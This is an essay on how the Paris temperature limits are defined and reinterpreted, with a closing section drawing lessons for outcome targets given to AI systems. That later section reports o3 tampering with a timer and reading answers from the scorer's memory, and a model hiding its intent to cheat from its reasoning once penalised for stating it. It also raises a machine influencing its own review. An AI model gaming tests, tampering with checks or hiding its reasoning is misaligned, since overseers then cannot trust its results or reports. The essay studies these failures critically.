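A full 20-year average can confirm that warming has passed 1.5°C only about ten years after it happens. If the trend crosses 1.5°C at the start of 2030, the 20 years around that date run from 2020 to 2039, and the last readings come in at the beginning of 2040. At the present rate, warming would by then be about 1.75°C, halfway between the 1.5°C and 2°C targets.

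Averages that include projections, like the WMO's estimate for 2015 to 2034, avoid the wait, but then the announcement depends partly on a forecast.

### What one year above 1.5°C implies

A single hot year doesn't count as a breach of a limit, but it is evidence that the long-term average may be reaching it. In a 2025 paper in Nature Climate Change, Emanuele Bevacqua, Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and Jakob Zscheischler looked at warming levels the world had already passed, from 0.6 to 1.0°C in steps of 0.1°C. For each level, the first single year above it fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. For example, 2015 was the first year above 1°C, and the Met Office's average for 2003 to 2022 was 1.03°C.

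They then used climate models to test whether the pattern would hold at 1.5°C, and found that it would unless governments cut emissions very sharply. They concluded that the world is most probably already inside the 20-year period that will average 1.5°C.

The warming trend crosses a limit in the middle of the 20-year period, ten years after it starts. At 0.27°C per decade, the trend is 0.27°C below the limit ten years before the crossing, and natural variability rarely lifts a single year that far. The first year above the limit therefore tends to come less than ten years before the trend crosses it. If warming slowed to 0.1°C per decade, the trend would be only 0.1°C below the limit ten years before the crossing. An ordinary El Niño could then push one year over the limit long before the average reached it, and the average might never reach it.

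A 20-year period that includes 2024 can start as late as 2024, which would put its midpoint at the beginning of 2034. So the study implies a crossing by about 2034, a little later than the trend suggests, but it doesn't imply that the crossing has already happened.

### How far is "well below"?

As the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C shrinks, the meaning of "well below 2°C" matters more. Most official interpretations treat the phrase as a probability of staying below 2°C. At Cancún, governments had promised to stay "below" 2°C, which analysts generally took to mean a 66% chance of doing so, the IPCC's threshold for "likely". In Paris, governments added the word "well". UNEP and the International Energy Agency kept using 66%, while some researchers took the stronger wording to mean 83% or 90%.

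Lamboll and Rogelj argue in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement’s limit of well below 2 °C* that all of these readings get weaker over time, even if nobody changes them. Someone who planned in 2015 for a 90% chance of staying below 2°C had to aim far under it, in case the climate responded more strongly than expected. By 2060 much of that warming will have happened and been measured. With less uncertainty left, governments could allow more emissions and still have a 90% chance.

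A toy version shows the size of the effect. Suppose forecasts of peak warming form a bell curve with standard deviation s. For a 90% chance of staying below 2°C, the middle forecast can be no higher than:

highest median = 2 − 1.28 × s

For a 90% chance of staying below 2°C, median warming can be at most 1.54°C when s is 0.36°C, 1.77°C when s is half that, and 1.94°C when s is 0.05°C. A smaller s therefore allows expected warming to come closer to 2°C with the same chance of success.

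Lamboll and Rogelj did the conversion properly, with large sets of emissions scenarios and simple climate models. These are their results for MAGICC, the model that Meinshausen and colleagues had used for their 2009 budgets:

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Median peak warming, by the science of 2013–14 | Median peak warming, by the science of 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83°C | 1.85°C |
| 83% | 1.63°C | 1.67°C |
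| 90% | 1.54°C | 1.57°C |

Every figure rose in less than a decade. The rise in the middle row equals the warming from about two years of carbon dioxide emissions. In a second model, FaIR, the same row rose only from 1.65 to 1.67°C, and the two columns also use different sets of scenarios. So the drift to date is small and hard to distinguish from differences between models and scenarios. The case for expecting more drift rests mainly on the reasoning, which seems right.

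They propose converting the odds into a median once, using the science available when governments adopted the agreement, and then keeping that median fixed. New research could still change the allowed emissions but not the allowed warming.

To choose the median, they argue that "well below" 2°C must mean better odds than Cancún's 66%, so the median has to be under 1.83°C. An 83% chance of staying below 2°C gives a median of 1.63°C. The International Energy Agency had also considered a 66% chance of staying below 1.8°C, which gives a median of about 1.65°C. After rounding, they settle on a range of 1.65 to 1.8°C. They note that reading "well below" as a 90% chance gives a median very close to 1.5°C. The two halves of the Paris goal would then be nearly the same, which few of the governments that negotiated them can have intended.

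Lamboll and Rogelj argue that warming that stops at 1.97°C isn't "well below" 2°C in the ordinary sense of the words, however precisely anyone predicted it. A critic could reply that if "well below" was a margin for error, the drift is harmless, because a safety margin is supposed to shrink as knowledge improves. An engineer, for example, can load a cable more heavily after testing its strength. Lamboll and Rogelj's reading is better, since the experts who advised governments before Paris wanted to lower the limit because of the damage they expected below 2°C, and better forecasts don't reduce that damage.

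The choice greatly affects how much can be emitted. Forster and colleagues' carbon budgets for an even chance of staying below 1.7°C and 2°C differ by about 13 years of emissions at the current rate. But a median limit has its own weakness, because it can hide a large risk. On current science, a median of 1.8°C still leaves nearly a 30% chance of passing 2°C.

### UNEP moves the benchmark

UNEP published two reports on exceeding 1.5°C in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Limiting Overshoot*, came out on 2 September and recommended a path of "overshoot, peak, and decline", according to IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot as world set to cross*. Carrier Management (2026) reported that warming would peak at around 1.8°C in the best case. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that it would then fall to 1.5°C by the end of the century, while The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating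 at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) gave 1.6°C.

In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics complained that UNEP had barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

The second report, the annual Emissions Gap Report of 21 October, changed the 1.5°C path to which UNEP compares national pledges. Until 2025, that path allowed warming to exceed the limit by less than 0.1°C before coming back down. UNEP now considers that impossible and uses a path with the "lowest possible" overshoot instead.

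To find it, researchers modelled emissions cuts starting in 2025. According to Rogelj, who contributed to the report, they kept the near-term growth of wind, solar, nuclear power and carbon storage in line with current trends and planned projects. They also set limits to protect food supplies and wildlife. The resulting path has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares this path with the old one, using the UNEP summary reposted by Desdemona Despair, Rogelj's account and UNEP's 2025 figures.

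| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts start | 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | About 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Cut needed by 2030 | 43% from 2019 | 18% from 2025 |
| Cut needed by 2035 | 55% from 2019 | 45% from 2025 |
| Average yearly cut | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Gap between pledges and path in 2035 | 25 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |

The gap in the last row is 9 billion tonnes smaller, even though the pledges are the same. Rogelj stressed that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress" and described the change as "a smaller gap but a worse future".

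The new path is also harder to follow. Emissions have to fall faster each year because governments have less time. People also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, which would take about 145 years at today's rate of removal.

UNEP also updated its path for staying below 2°C, giving it a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.9°C. Lamboll and Rogelj's figures suggest that this corresponds to a median peak of roughly 1.75°C, so even this looser path would probably pass their test for "well below 2°C". Pledges fall short of this path by 6 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 16 billion for the path that returns to 1.5°C. Aiming to return to 1.5°C therefore still adds about 10 billion tonnes to the cuts governments would have to make by then.

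Climate Action Tracker made a similar change in November and renamed its benchmark from "Paris-compatible" to "Paris-aligned". Under the new benchmark, warming peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s, as in UNEP's path, but then falls to 1.2–1.3°C by 2100, which is much harder to achieve. If all the cooling came from carbon dioxide removal, about a trillion tonnes would have to be removed, though cuts in methane would provide some of the cooling.

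Both groups use the word "overshoot", which implies that the temperature will come back down. But even if governments kept every pledge they have made, including the distant net-zero targets, warming in 2100 would be 1.9°C by Climate Action Tracker's estimate and 2.1°C by UNEP's, so it would not return to 1.5°C this century.

UNEP's new path was also out of date when it appeared. It requires stringent cuts from 2025, but greenhouse gas emissions hardly changed that year. UNEP warned that the lowest path will also become impossible if cuts don't begin. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

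### A lasting duty or a moving target?

UN officials contradicted one another about what this meant for the 1.5°C goal. In September Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, told journalists that the 1.5°C target "is still the goal" but that the world would now have to approach it "from above". In October Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, said that the world could still attain the goals of the Paris Agreement (quoted in Shah, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*, 2026). On the same day the UN's information office for Western Europe announced that the 1.5°C goal was "no longer viable" (UNRIC, *Climate*, 2026).

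In a 2016 article on "the inherent inconsistency of climate policymaking", the German political scientist Oliver Geden offered an explanation for this kind of muddle. He argued that scientists expect politicians' talk, decisions and actions to fit together, while politicians often treat them separately and aim them at different audiences. An ambitious target can satisfy people who want action and so take the place of action. If he is right, the combination of a strict goal and weak policies is fairly stable, and more evidence of the gap between them won't end it.

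Geden also co-wrote the 2017 comment in Nature Geoscience calling for limits on overshoot. Without such limits, nobody can show that a government has failed, because any amount of warming above 1.5°C might be temporary, and most of the people who promised to reverse it will have died by 2100.

Rogelj and Rajamani defended the opposite position in a 2025 Science article whose title calls the pursuit of 1.5°C "a legal and ethical imperative". They argue that the promise governments made in the treaty, to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, doesn't expire when the temperature passes that level. In the meantime, governments must keep warming "well below 2°C".

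Lamboll and Rogelj find further support in Article 4.1, because the balance it calls for between emissions and removals covers all greenhouse gases. Some methane and nitrous oxide will probably always escape from farms, so people would have to remove extra carbon dioxide to offset them. Carbon dioxide in the air would then fall, and the temperature would gradually fall with it.

The best reason to accept Rogelj and Rajamani's view that a limit still applies after the world passes it is that the alternative rewards failure. If the limit lapsed, the governments that had done most to break it would be free of it, and the island states that asked for it would lose their main legal argument.

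A duty to keep overshoot as small and short as possible has no set amount or deadline until somebody supplies them. UNEP's numbers describe what is still possible at the time of writing, so they loosen with each year of delay. A government that does nothing is therefore allowed a higher peak in the next report, even if the cuts it has to make become steeper. Lamboll and Rogelj object to much the same drift in "well below 2°C", and Rogelj also contributed to the UNEP work.

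UNEP calls its new path "still aligned" with the Paris goal, but warming on that path exceeds 1.5°C by more than the legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam think the treaty allows.

The charge of redefinition is partly fair. UNEP did redefine what meeting 1.5°C involves, but it published the old gap next to the new one and explained the change. Staying below 1.5°C was the usual test of success, and the world is going to fail it. The duty to return to 1.5°C can remain after that failure, but it would be easier to enforce if governments set a limit on peak warming now and refused to raise it. A return would not undo everything. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote the September report, said in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, "Returning to 1.5ºC doesn’t mean we return to the same world we left".

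### Belém acknowledges it

Governments first faced this question at COP30 in Belém in November 2025. Earlier that month, in the United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called a temporary overshoot inevitable.

The main decision at Belém was the Global Mutirão, named after a Brazilian word for collective effort. It was the first COP text to acknowledge a likely overshoot, according to bne IntelliNews' *COP30 didn’t go far enough to address the Climes Crisis*. Governments reaffirmed both temperature goals, although some people had feared they would use the decision to retreat from 1.5°C. They also resolved to limit "both the magnitude and duration of any temperature overshoot", as quoted in RELX's *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’*.

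Governments also kept the old emissions figures for limiting warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot, including a 43% cut from 2019 levels by 2030. Emissions in 2025 were no lower than in 2019, so reaching that figure would have meant cutting them by more than 10% a year for five years. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell by only about half that annual rate in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. Governments had thus admitted in the decision that warming would pass the limit, while still citing cuts that would have made sense only if it barely did.

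The decision didn't mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP30* reports that dozens of countries had wanted a plan for moving away from them, but accepted the Brazilian presidency's offer to draw up "roadmaps" outside the formal talks. Governments left further work on the temperature goal to the Belém Mission to 1.5, which was due to report a year later, according to WRI.

### Antalya agrees on nothing

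COP31 met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, a few weeks after UNEP declared the old path closed. Türkiye hosted and Australia led the negotiations, a compromise that had ended their long dispute over hosting. The two countries drafted an "Antalya pact" to state the conference's main political message.

The Antalya pact failed in the final hours of COP31. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The talks, the longest COP in history, ended on 22 November, two days late. Wright (2026) notes in *COP31 ends without Antalya pact. Time to rebuild trust* that governments remained divided over how to respond to exceeding the limit.

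Third World Network's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU. It reports that European negotiators threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. It also says many developing countries were ready to accept the pact, although they thought it offered far too little money and already favoured European priorities.

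The two accounts differ over who was being unreasonable, but in both the fight was about fossil fuels and money. Governments had similar trouble at Copenhagen in 2009, when they could agree on a temperature but not on who would do what to stay below it. This time, some of the strongest supporters of 1.5°C chose no pact over one without the means to return to that limit. Whether that was principled or reckless depends on what they can win next year. They gave up little of substance, since the pact was weak on the points that affect warming.

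The conference produced some agreements, on adaptation planning, support for workers in declining industries and help for countries hit by disasters. About 80 countries also signed a separate pledge to get 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. But Chatterjee and Kung report that governments couldn't agree on guidance for national climate plans or on their work programme for cutting emissions. Under the convention's draft rules, both go automatically onto the agenda of the next COP. Governments would have had to use the guidance and the work programme to turn a new peak or a faster rate of cuts into instructions.

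Governments also review the temperature goal itself periodically. The first review, from 2013 to 2015, helped bring 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement. The second was less open, because when governments set its terms in 2019, they decided that it would not change or redefine the goal. Carbon Brief lists the review of the long-term goal among the subjects of the Antalya negotiations.

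## What follows for outcome targets given to AI systems?

People can give an AI system an outcome target in the same form as the Paris limits, specifying a result, such as warming of no more than 1.5°C, and leaving the means open. Governments have mostly failed by doing too little. A capable AI system might instead fail by searching through millions of plans and carrying out one that meets the limit but harms something nobody mentioned.

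### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers, and the history of the temperature targets includes something close to each.

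The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus a random error. The plan with the highest score out of thousands will probably have an error that raised its score. If quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, only half of that plan's lead over the average plan is real, on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A program that picks the plan with the lowest simulated temperature will likewise tend to pick one whose warming the simulator underestimates.

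In extremal failures, the search moves beyond the range in which anyone has observed the link between measure and goal. Planting some trees removes carbon dioxide from the air and does little harm, but no one has experience of covering 6 million square kilometres with energy crops, as some 1.5°C pathways do.

Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure without changing what it was meant to track. Temperature is a fair guide to ocean acidity as long as carbon dioxide drives both, but reflective particles in the atmosphere would lower the temperature without making the ocean less acidic.

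Adversarial failures come from other people with their own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Forest accounting is a milder example from climate policy. Many governments use a method that makes them look closer to net zero than the scientists' method does, though they may not have chosen it for that reason.

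*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial class is too broad and that regressional error hardly seems to be what Goodhart meant. Both objections are probably right, but the distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a more accurate simulator reduces random error but doesn't stop people from gaming a target, as the rat catchers did.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. A simulator's low average error is therefore poor reassurance, because if some rare plan looks excellent but is terrible, a thorough search is quite likely to find it.

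### What happens to the things left out

An incomplete objective can be worse than useless even if the machine measures everything in it perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this with a model in which a person cares about several things but tells a machine about only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one thing requires less of another. The machine keeps improving the things on its list, eventually at the expense of the things left off it.

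Their example is a video site whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's welfare is the sum of these four values, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the designer mentions only revenue and engagement, the machine can raise those two to about 7.1 each by letting the others drop to zero. The sum of those two then rises from 10 to about 14, while the designer's welfare falls from 20 to about 14.

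Here the loss stops at 6 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, but the theorem is about cases with no such floor. For any level of welfare, however low, a machine that fully optimises the incomplete objective will eventually push welfare below it if at least one omitted thing can get bad enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete objective in their model exactly when, for any level of welfare, the possible worlds at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet this condition.

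The proof depends on strong assumptions: the machine optimises its target as far as possible, nobody stops it or changes its instructions, and everything people care about eventually competes for the same resources. Closing a coal plant both reduces warming and cleans the air, so a climate planner could do a lot of good before it ran out of such gains, and the theorem describes only what happens after that.

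A temperature limit also differs from the objectives in the theorem because a planner has no reason to reduce warming further once it is below the limit. But nearly everyone who wants to meet the 1.5°C target wants to do so at the lowest cost, and a planner can often find a slightly cheaper plan by sacrificing something that isn't in its instructions.

### A planner told to keep warming under 1.5°C

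A toy planner shows how this works. All the numbers in this example are invented. Without any action, warming reaches 2.5°C and the pH of surface seawater falls by 0.30. The planner has to avoid ten tenths of a degree, and it can do so in three ways:

- Emissions cuts cost 2 units for the first tenth of a degree, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on.
- Carbon dioxide removal costs 9 units for each tenth.
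- Reflective particles cost 1 unit for each tenth.

Each tenth of a degree of warming that the planner avoids through cuts or removal also reduces the fall in pH by 0.02. Particles have no effect on pH. The table shows the cheapest plan under four sets of instructions, with each method's contribution in tenths of a degree.

| Instruction | Cuts | Removal | Particles | Cost | Fall in pH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
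| Stay under 1.5°C at least cost | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| The same, with pH falling by no more than 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 34 | 0.20 |
| The same, without particles | 4 | 6 | 0 | 74 | 0.10 |
| The same, with at most 2 tenths from removal | 8 | 2 | 0 | 90 | 0.10 |

The plan in the top row follows its instruction fully but does nothing about carbon dioxide. Adding the acidity limit more than triples the cost, and the pH ends up exactly at the limit because a safety margin would add expense and wasn't required. Half of the cooling still comes from particles that people have to keep replacing. If the designer bans particles, the planner uses carbon dioxide removal instead, which may take up other people's farmland.

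Each rule fixes a problem that somebody had already thought of. The planner also can't determine whether avoiding particles is worth an extra 40 units, because that depends on how people value things its numbers don't include.

### Climate objectives in simulated worlds

Researchers have given learning programs climate objectives in simplified models, mostly through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. These programs do not control the real climate, and the models are crude, so the results are mainly useful for showing how a program responds to the way its reward is written.

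In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) put a program in charge of a simulated world with only three quantities: carbon in the air, economic output and know-how about renewable energy. The program could slow economic growth, tax carbon, subsidise renewables, combine these measures or do nothing. It had to keep carbon below a ceiling and output above $40 trillion a year.

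One reward gave the program a point for every step it spent inside both limits. Some runs ended in a world powered by renewables. Others settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the limits, where the program had to keep intervening forever and could no longer reach the renewable world. Both kinds of run could earn the same score. When Strnad and colleagues instead rewarded distance from the limits, every run ended in the renewable world after enough training.

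A program gains nothing by keeping a margin below a pass-or-fail limit. "Well below 2°C" is a little closer to a reward for distance from the limit, which may be the best argument for the word "well". But the distance reward has oddities too, such as favouring a renewable world in which economic output grows without end.

In a larger model, the program often learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60. This kept it within the limits for decades but broke the carbon limit after year 100. The program needed many more training runs to learn to act early, and real governments have no such runs to learn from.

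#### Cooling patterns

Solar geoengineering is an obvious case for this kind of program because the results depend so much on where the particles go. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed a program that would decide each year how much aerosol to release in each of 73 bands of latitude. Its reward falls as rainfall and temperature move away from pre-industrial levels, measured in the place where they have changed most rather than as a global average.

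This improves on a global temperature target because good weather elsewhere can't mask a drought in the Sahel. It still leaves out ocean acidity, and each trial lasts only ten years, so a program would not be penalized if the cooling stopped in year eleven. The paper is only a proposal and reports no trained program.

*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) got further, training a cooling strategy in one climate model and replaying it in two others. The strategy scored almost the same as a simple fixed pattern matched to the warming. The set-up changes sea surface temperatures directly and leaves out the behaviour of the particles and the ocean's response, so it can't test many of the side effects that worry people most.

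#### Negotiating regions

In the negotiation experiments, each program represents a region and pursues its own reward. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, built a simulation called RICE-N in which that reward comes only from the consumption of the region's own people. Warming affects the reward only by reducing what the region can produce. When pairs of regions could propose and accept minimum emissions cuts, the world warmed less than it did without negotiation. But the software prevented regions from breaking accepted agreements, which no treaty can do.

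The team then ran a competition for better rules. Its *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings* (2023) reports that simulated warming reached 4.43°C by 2100 without negotiation and 2.09°C under the winning entry, in which regions form clubs and put tariffs on imports from outsiders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such a club sustains itself in the versions tested. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's argument for trade restrictions modeled on the Montreal Protocol.

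*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, October 2026) is a successor that allows countries to cheat. It simulated four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. Each country's reward was minus the sum of its climate damage and policy costs, and some versions also subtracted a penalty for breaking a promise on methane. These are the results for medium climate damage, with three runs of each version.

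| Penalty for a broken promise | Peak warming | Highest average cut promised (maximum 1) | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54–1.56°C | not given | not given |
| Low | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.68 | 5 to 15 of 69 |
| Medium | 1.47°C | 0.83 | 0 |
| High | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.32 | 0 |

Promises without penalties did little to stop free-riding. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious promises, and some accepted no proposals at all. Their compliance was perfect, so the agreement scored as well on the share of promises kept as the version with a medium penalty. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that strict enforcement discourages ambition. But peak warming was no higher with the high penalty, and the countries made cuts they hadn't promised, though in the worst run they were worse off overall. Three runs are too few to settle the question.

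#### When the reward doesn't match the target

How a reward changes with warming can also matter. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve regions two shared rewards, world output and 1 divided by the global temperature rise. Cutting warming from 3 to 2.5°C raises the temperature reward by 0.07, while cutting it from 2 to 1.5°C raises it by 0.17, about two and a half times as much. In most damage estimates, the half degree at the higher temperature matters more. If damage grows with the square of warming, the cut from 3 to 2.5°C prevents about 1.6 times as much damage as the cut from 2 to 1.5°C. The output reward includes climate damage, which partly offsets the temperature reward's greater weight on the half degree nearer the Paris limits.

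*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest mismatch between aim and score. It had seven systems, one of them a language model, set a worldwide carbon price every five years up to 2060 in a detailed simulator. The aim was to end with no more than 2°C of warming, but the score didn't include that aim. It subtracted points for warming above 1.5°C along the way, policy costs, unequal emissions between regions and jumps in the price of electricity.

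One program, trained on a mock version of the simulator, set the carbon price at zero every time. Warming reached 2.26°C, so the program always missed the target. Its score of −0.85 was still better than the language model's typical best of −1.05, even though the language model met the target in six of its ten series of attempts. The best search method scored −0.71 and met the target in all ten series, but it had 24 attempts in each series, while the language model had three.

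A carbon price of zero did so well partly because of how cost is measured. The measure is revenue from the carbon price as a share of output, so a price of zero has a measured cost of zero. A price high enough to end all emissions would also raise no revenue, so its measured cost would be zero however much it damaged the economy.

Zhang and colleagues also found a fault in the simulator. For one plan, it gave a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060, but 1.96°C when they removed a faulty checking step. The search methods could not recognise an absurd result that scored well, so they could favour such a plan without any intent to cheat. The researchers warn that such faults may have affected the rankings, so the scores are better evidence about badly written rewards than about which method is best.

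### Would a machine take the number literally?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long warned about machines that pursue exactly what people ask for. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a future COP asking an AI system to make the oceans less acidic. The delegates know the risks, so they insist on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish. The system invents a catalyst that reduces the acidity, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Like the designer of the toy planner, the delegates ruled out only the harms they thought of.

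Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls this kind of story the myth of "dumb superintelligence". She argues that a system clever enough to redesign ocean chemistry should also know that people need to breathe. Language models have made her reply much stronger, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Unlike the toy planner, a current chatbot asked for the cheapest way to stay under 1.5°C will very probably mention acidity, rainfall and the people who would object.

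But a system can understand what people want and still do something else. In June 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported that when OpenAI's model o3 was given the task of writing a fast program, it found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that its program seemed fast. METR later asked o3 ten times whether it would behave like this if it were following the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

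o3 is an old model now, and newer ones may do this less often. The example still shows that inferring someone's intent and acting on it are separate abilities. Training had presumably rewarded o3 for high scores, including some that it got by cheating.

The carbon-price experiment offers weak evidence in the other direction. The score didn't include the 2°C target, but the language model still met it in six to eight series out of ten, depending on the version. The program with the zero price never met it. Perhaps the language model was partly aiming at what the researchers wanted. But random search, which had more attempts, also met the target in eight series out of ten.

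On balance, Russell's story now seems right about the danger, though wrong about the machine's ignorance. A system that reads "1.5°C" correctly but has learned to pursue the score is more worrying than one that misreads it.

### What could designers borrow from the treaties?

In Article 2.1(a), governments stated both the temperature limits and their purpose, which is to reduce harm from climate change. That gives people a reason to reject a plan that meets the limits but makes things worse. Russell proposes something similar for machines. A system should treat its stated objective as evidence of what people want, stay uncertain about the rest, and check with them before doing anything drastic. Such a planner would probably ask before choosing the plan in the top row of the table.

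The known weakness of this caution is that it lasts only while the system is uncertain about what people want. A system that becomes confident in a wrong idea of what they want no longer has a reason to ask. People also want different things. Small island states and oil exporters signed the same sentence for different reasons, so a system that tried to infer a single purpose behind it would have to favor some countries' reasons over others'.

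Some designers may want to reward progress towards the purpose directly, for example by giving a little credit for every new solar farm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can have very bad results. Suppose a system gets 100 points once for reaching the goal, followed by a thousand uneventful steps, for an average of about 0.1 points a step. If it instead stays at an intermediate stage that gives 5 points a step, it earns about fifty times as much and never reaches the goal.

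Article 4.1 limits how countries can meet the temperature target, because reflective particles alone can't satisfy it. The nearest technique in AI is a penalty for side effects. In one version, designers subtract points for any large difference between the world with the machine's actions and the world without them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm in their theorem disappears if the machine leaves everything its target omits exactly as it was. They add that this is very hard to do when the omitted things are numerous and unknown.

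Penalizing side effects is even harder for the climate, because ending the use of fossil fuels is itself an enormous change, and a general penalty on impact would discourage closing coal plants. A specific penalty has to be the right size, and in the toy planner a small difference in size can change the whole plan. Suppose the designer replaces the acidity limit with a charge for every tenth of a degree of warming that particles mask. With any charge below 8 units, the fall in pH stays above 0.20. With any charge above 8, the planner stops using particles and the cost jumps to 74. A hard limit avoids this problem, but someone has to know in advance where to set it.

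The argument over 1.5°C is a good reason to decide how to measure success before a limit gets close. Governments never specified an averaging period or a required probability, and they now have to interpret the limit when everyone can see who would benefit from each interpretation. The test for an AI system should likewise be set early and kept where the system can't alter it, since o3 could access both the timer and the answers used to test it. Someone should also check any result that seems too good, such as a global temperature below its nineteenth-century level.

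However, errors in a fixed test go uncorrected. Better data added 0.1°C to estimates of past warming in 2021, and a designer who had frozen the old record would have kept the error. Lamboll and Rogelj's proposal for "well below 2°C" is a sensible compromise, because it fixes the allowed warming but not the allowed emissions. Some distortion will remain whatever the designer does, since, as Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, some forms are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics.

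#### Review, and who does it

The 2013–2015 review helped lower the limit when evidence emerged of harm below 2°C. A theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also supports regular review. In it, a person regularly gives the machine a new list of the things whose improvement would currently help most. They prove that welfare then rises at every step, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

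In the model, the person can also see the whole state of the world at each review. But sea level responds to warming over centuries, so a harmful plan could pass many five-yearly reviews before the damage became visible. A review may also be unable to change the goal, as the governments' second one was. A machine that could influence its own review might make it similarly ineffective, and the proof assumes that the machine doesn't do this.

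Deciding how much warming is dangerous takes a value judgement, and the island states got 1.5°C into the treaty because they took part in the negotiations. Experts knew far more about the climate than most delegates, but they did not answer to voters. These considerations favour leaving changes to an AI system's objective to people who are accountable for those changes, and requiring their approval for steps that are hard to reverse.

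Human approval helps only if the approver understands what they are approving. An official who has to sign off hundreds of technical choices a day will soon approve them all without checking them. The system's own account of its plans may not help much. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. Accountable people can also revise a target for bad reasons, such as not wanting to admit that they missed it.

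### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the climate record is about governments that agreed on a target and then did too little to meet it, so we can't tell from it how a powerful optimiser would behave. The exception is the economic models behind the scenarios, which search for the cheapest way to meet the target. The paths they found overshoot it for decades and rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. This is the part of the record most relevant to AI, though the models are far simpler than a language model.

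Climate treaties need the agreement of many governments that act slowly. This made the temperature limits hard to strengthen, but it also gave people decades to notice mistakes and argue about them. A single company can change an AI system's objective in an afternoon without consulting the people it affects. It can also test the new objective in simulation thousands of times, which governments could not do with the temperature limits.

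Vague wording helped governments agree, but a designer working alone doesn't need it for that purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing objectives for machines to writing contracts, since neither can cover every situation in advance. When a treaty or contract leaves a gap, the parties can argue about it and a court may eventually fill it, as the International Court of Justice did when it ruled that 1.5°C is the primary goal. A machine may act on whichever reading its training has made most likely, so a vague objective is safe only if the machine checks with a person before acting.

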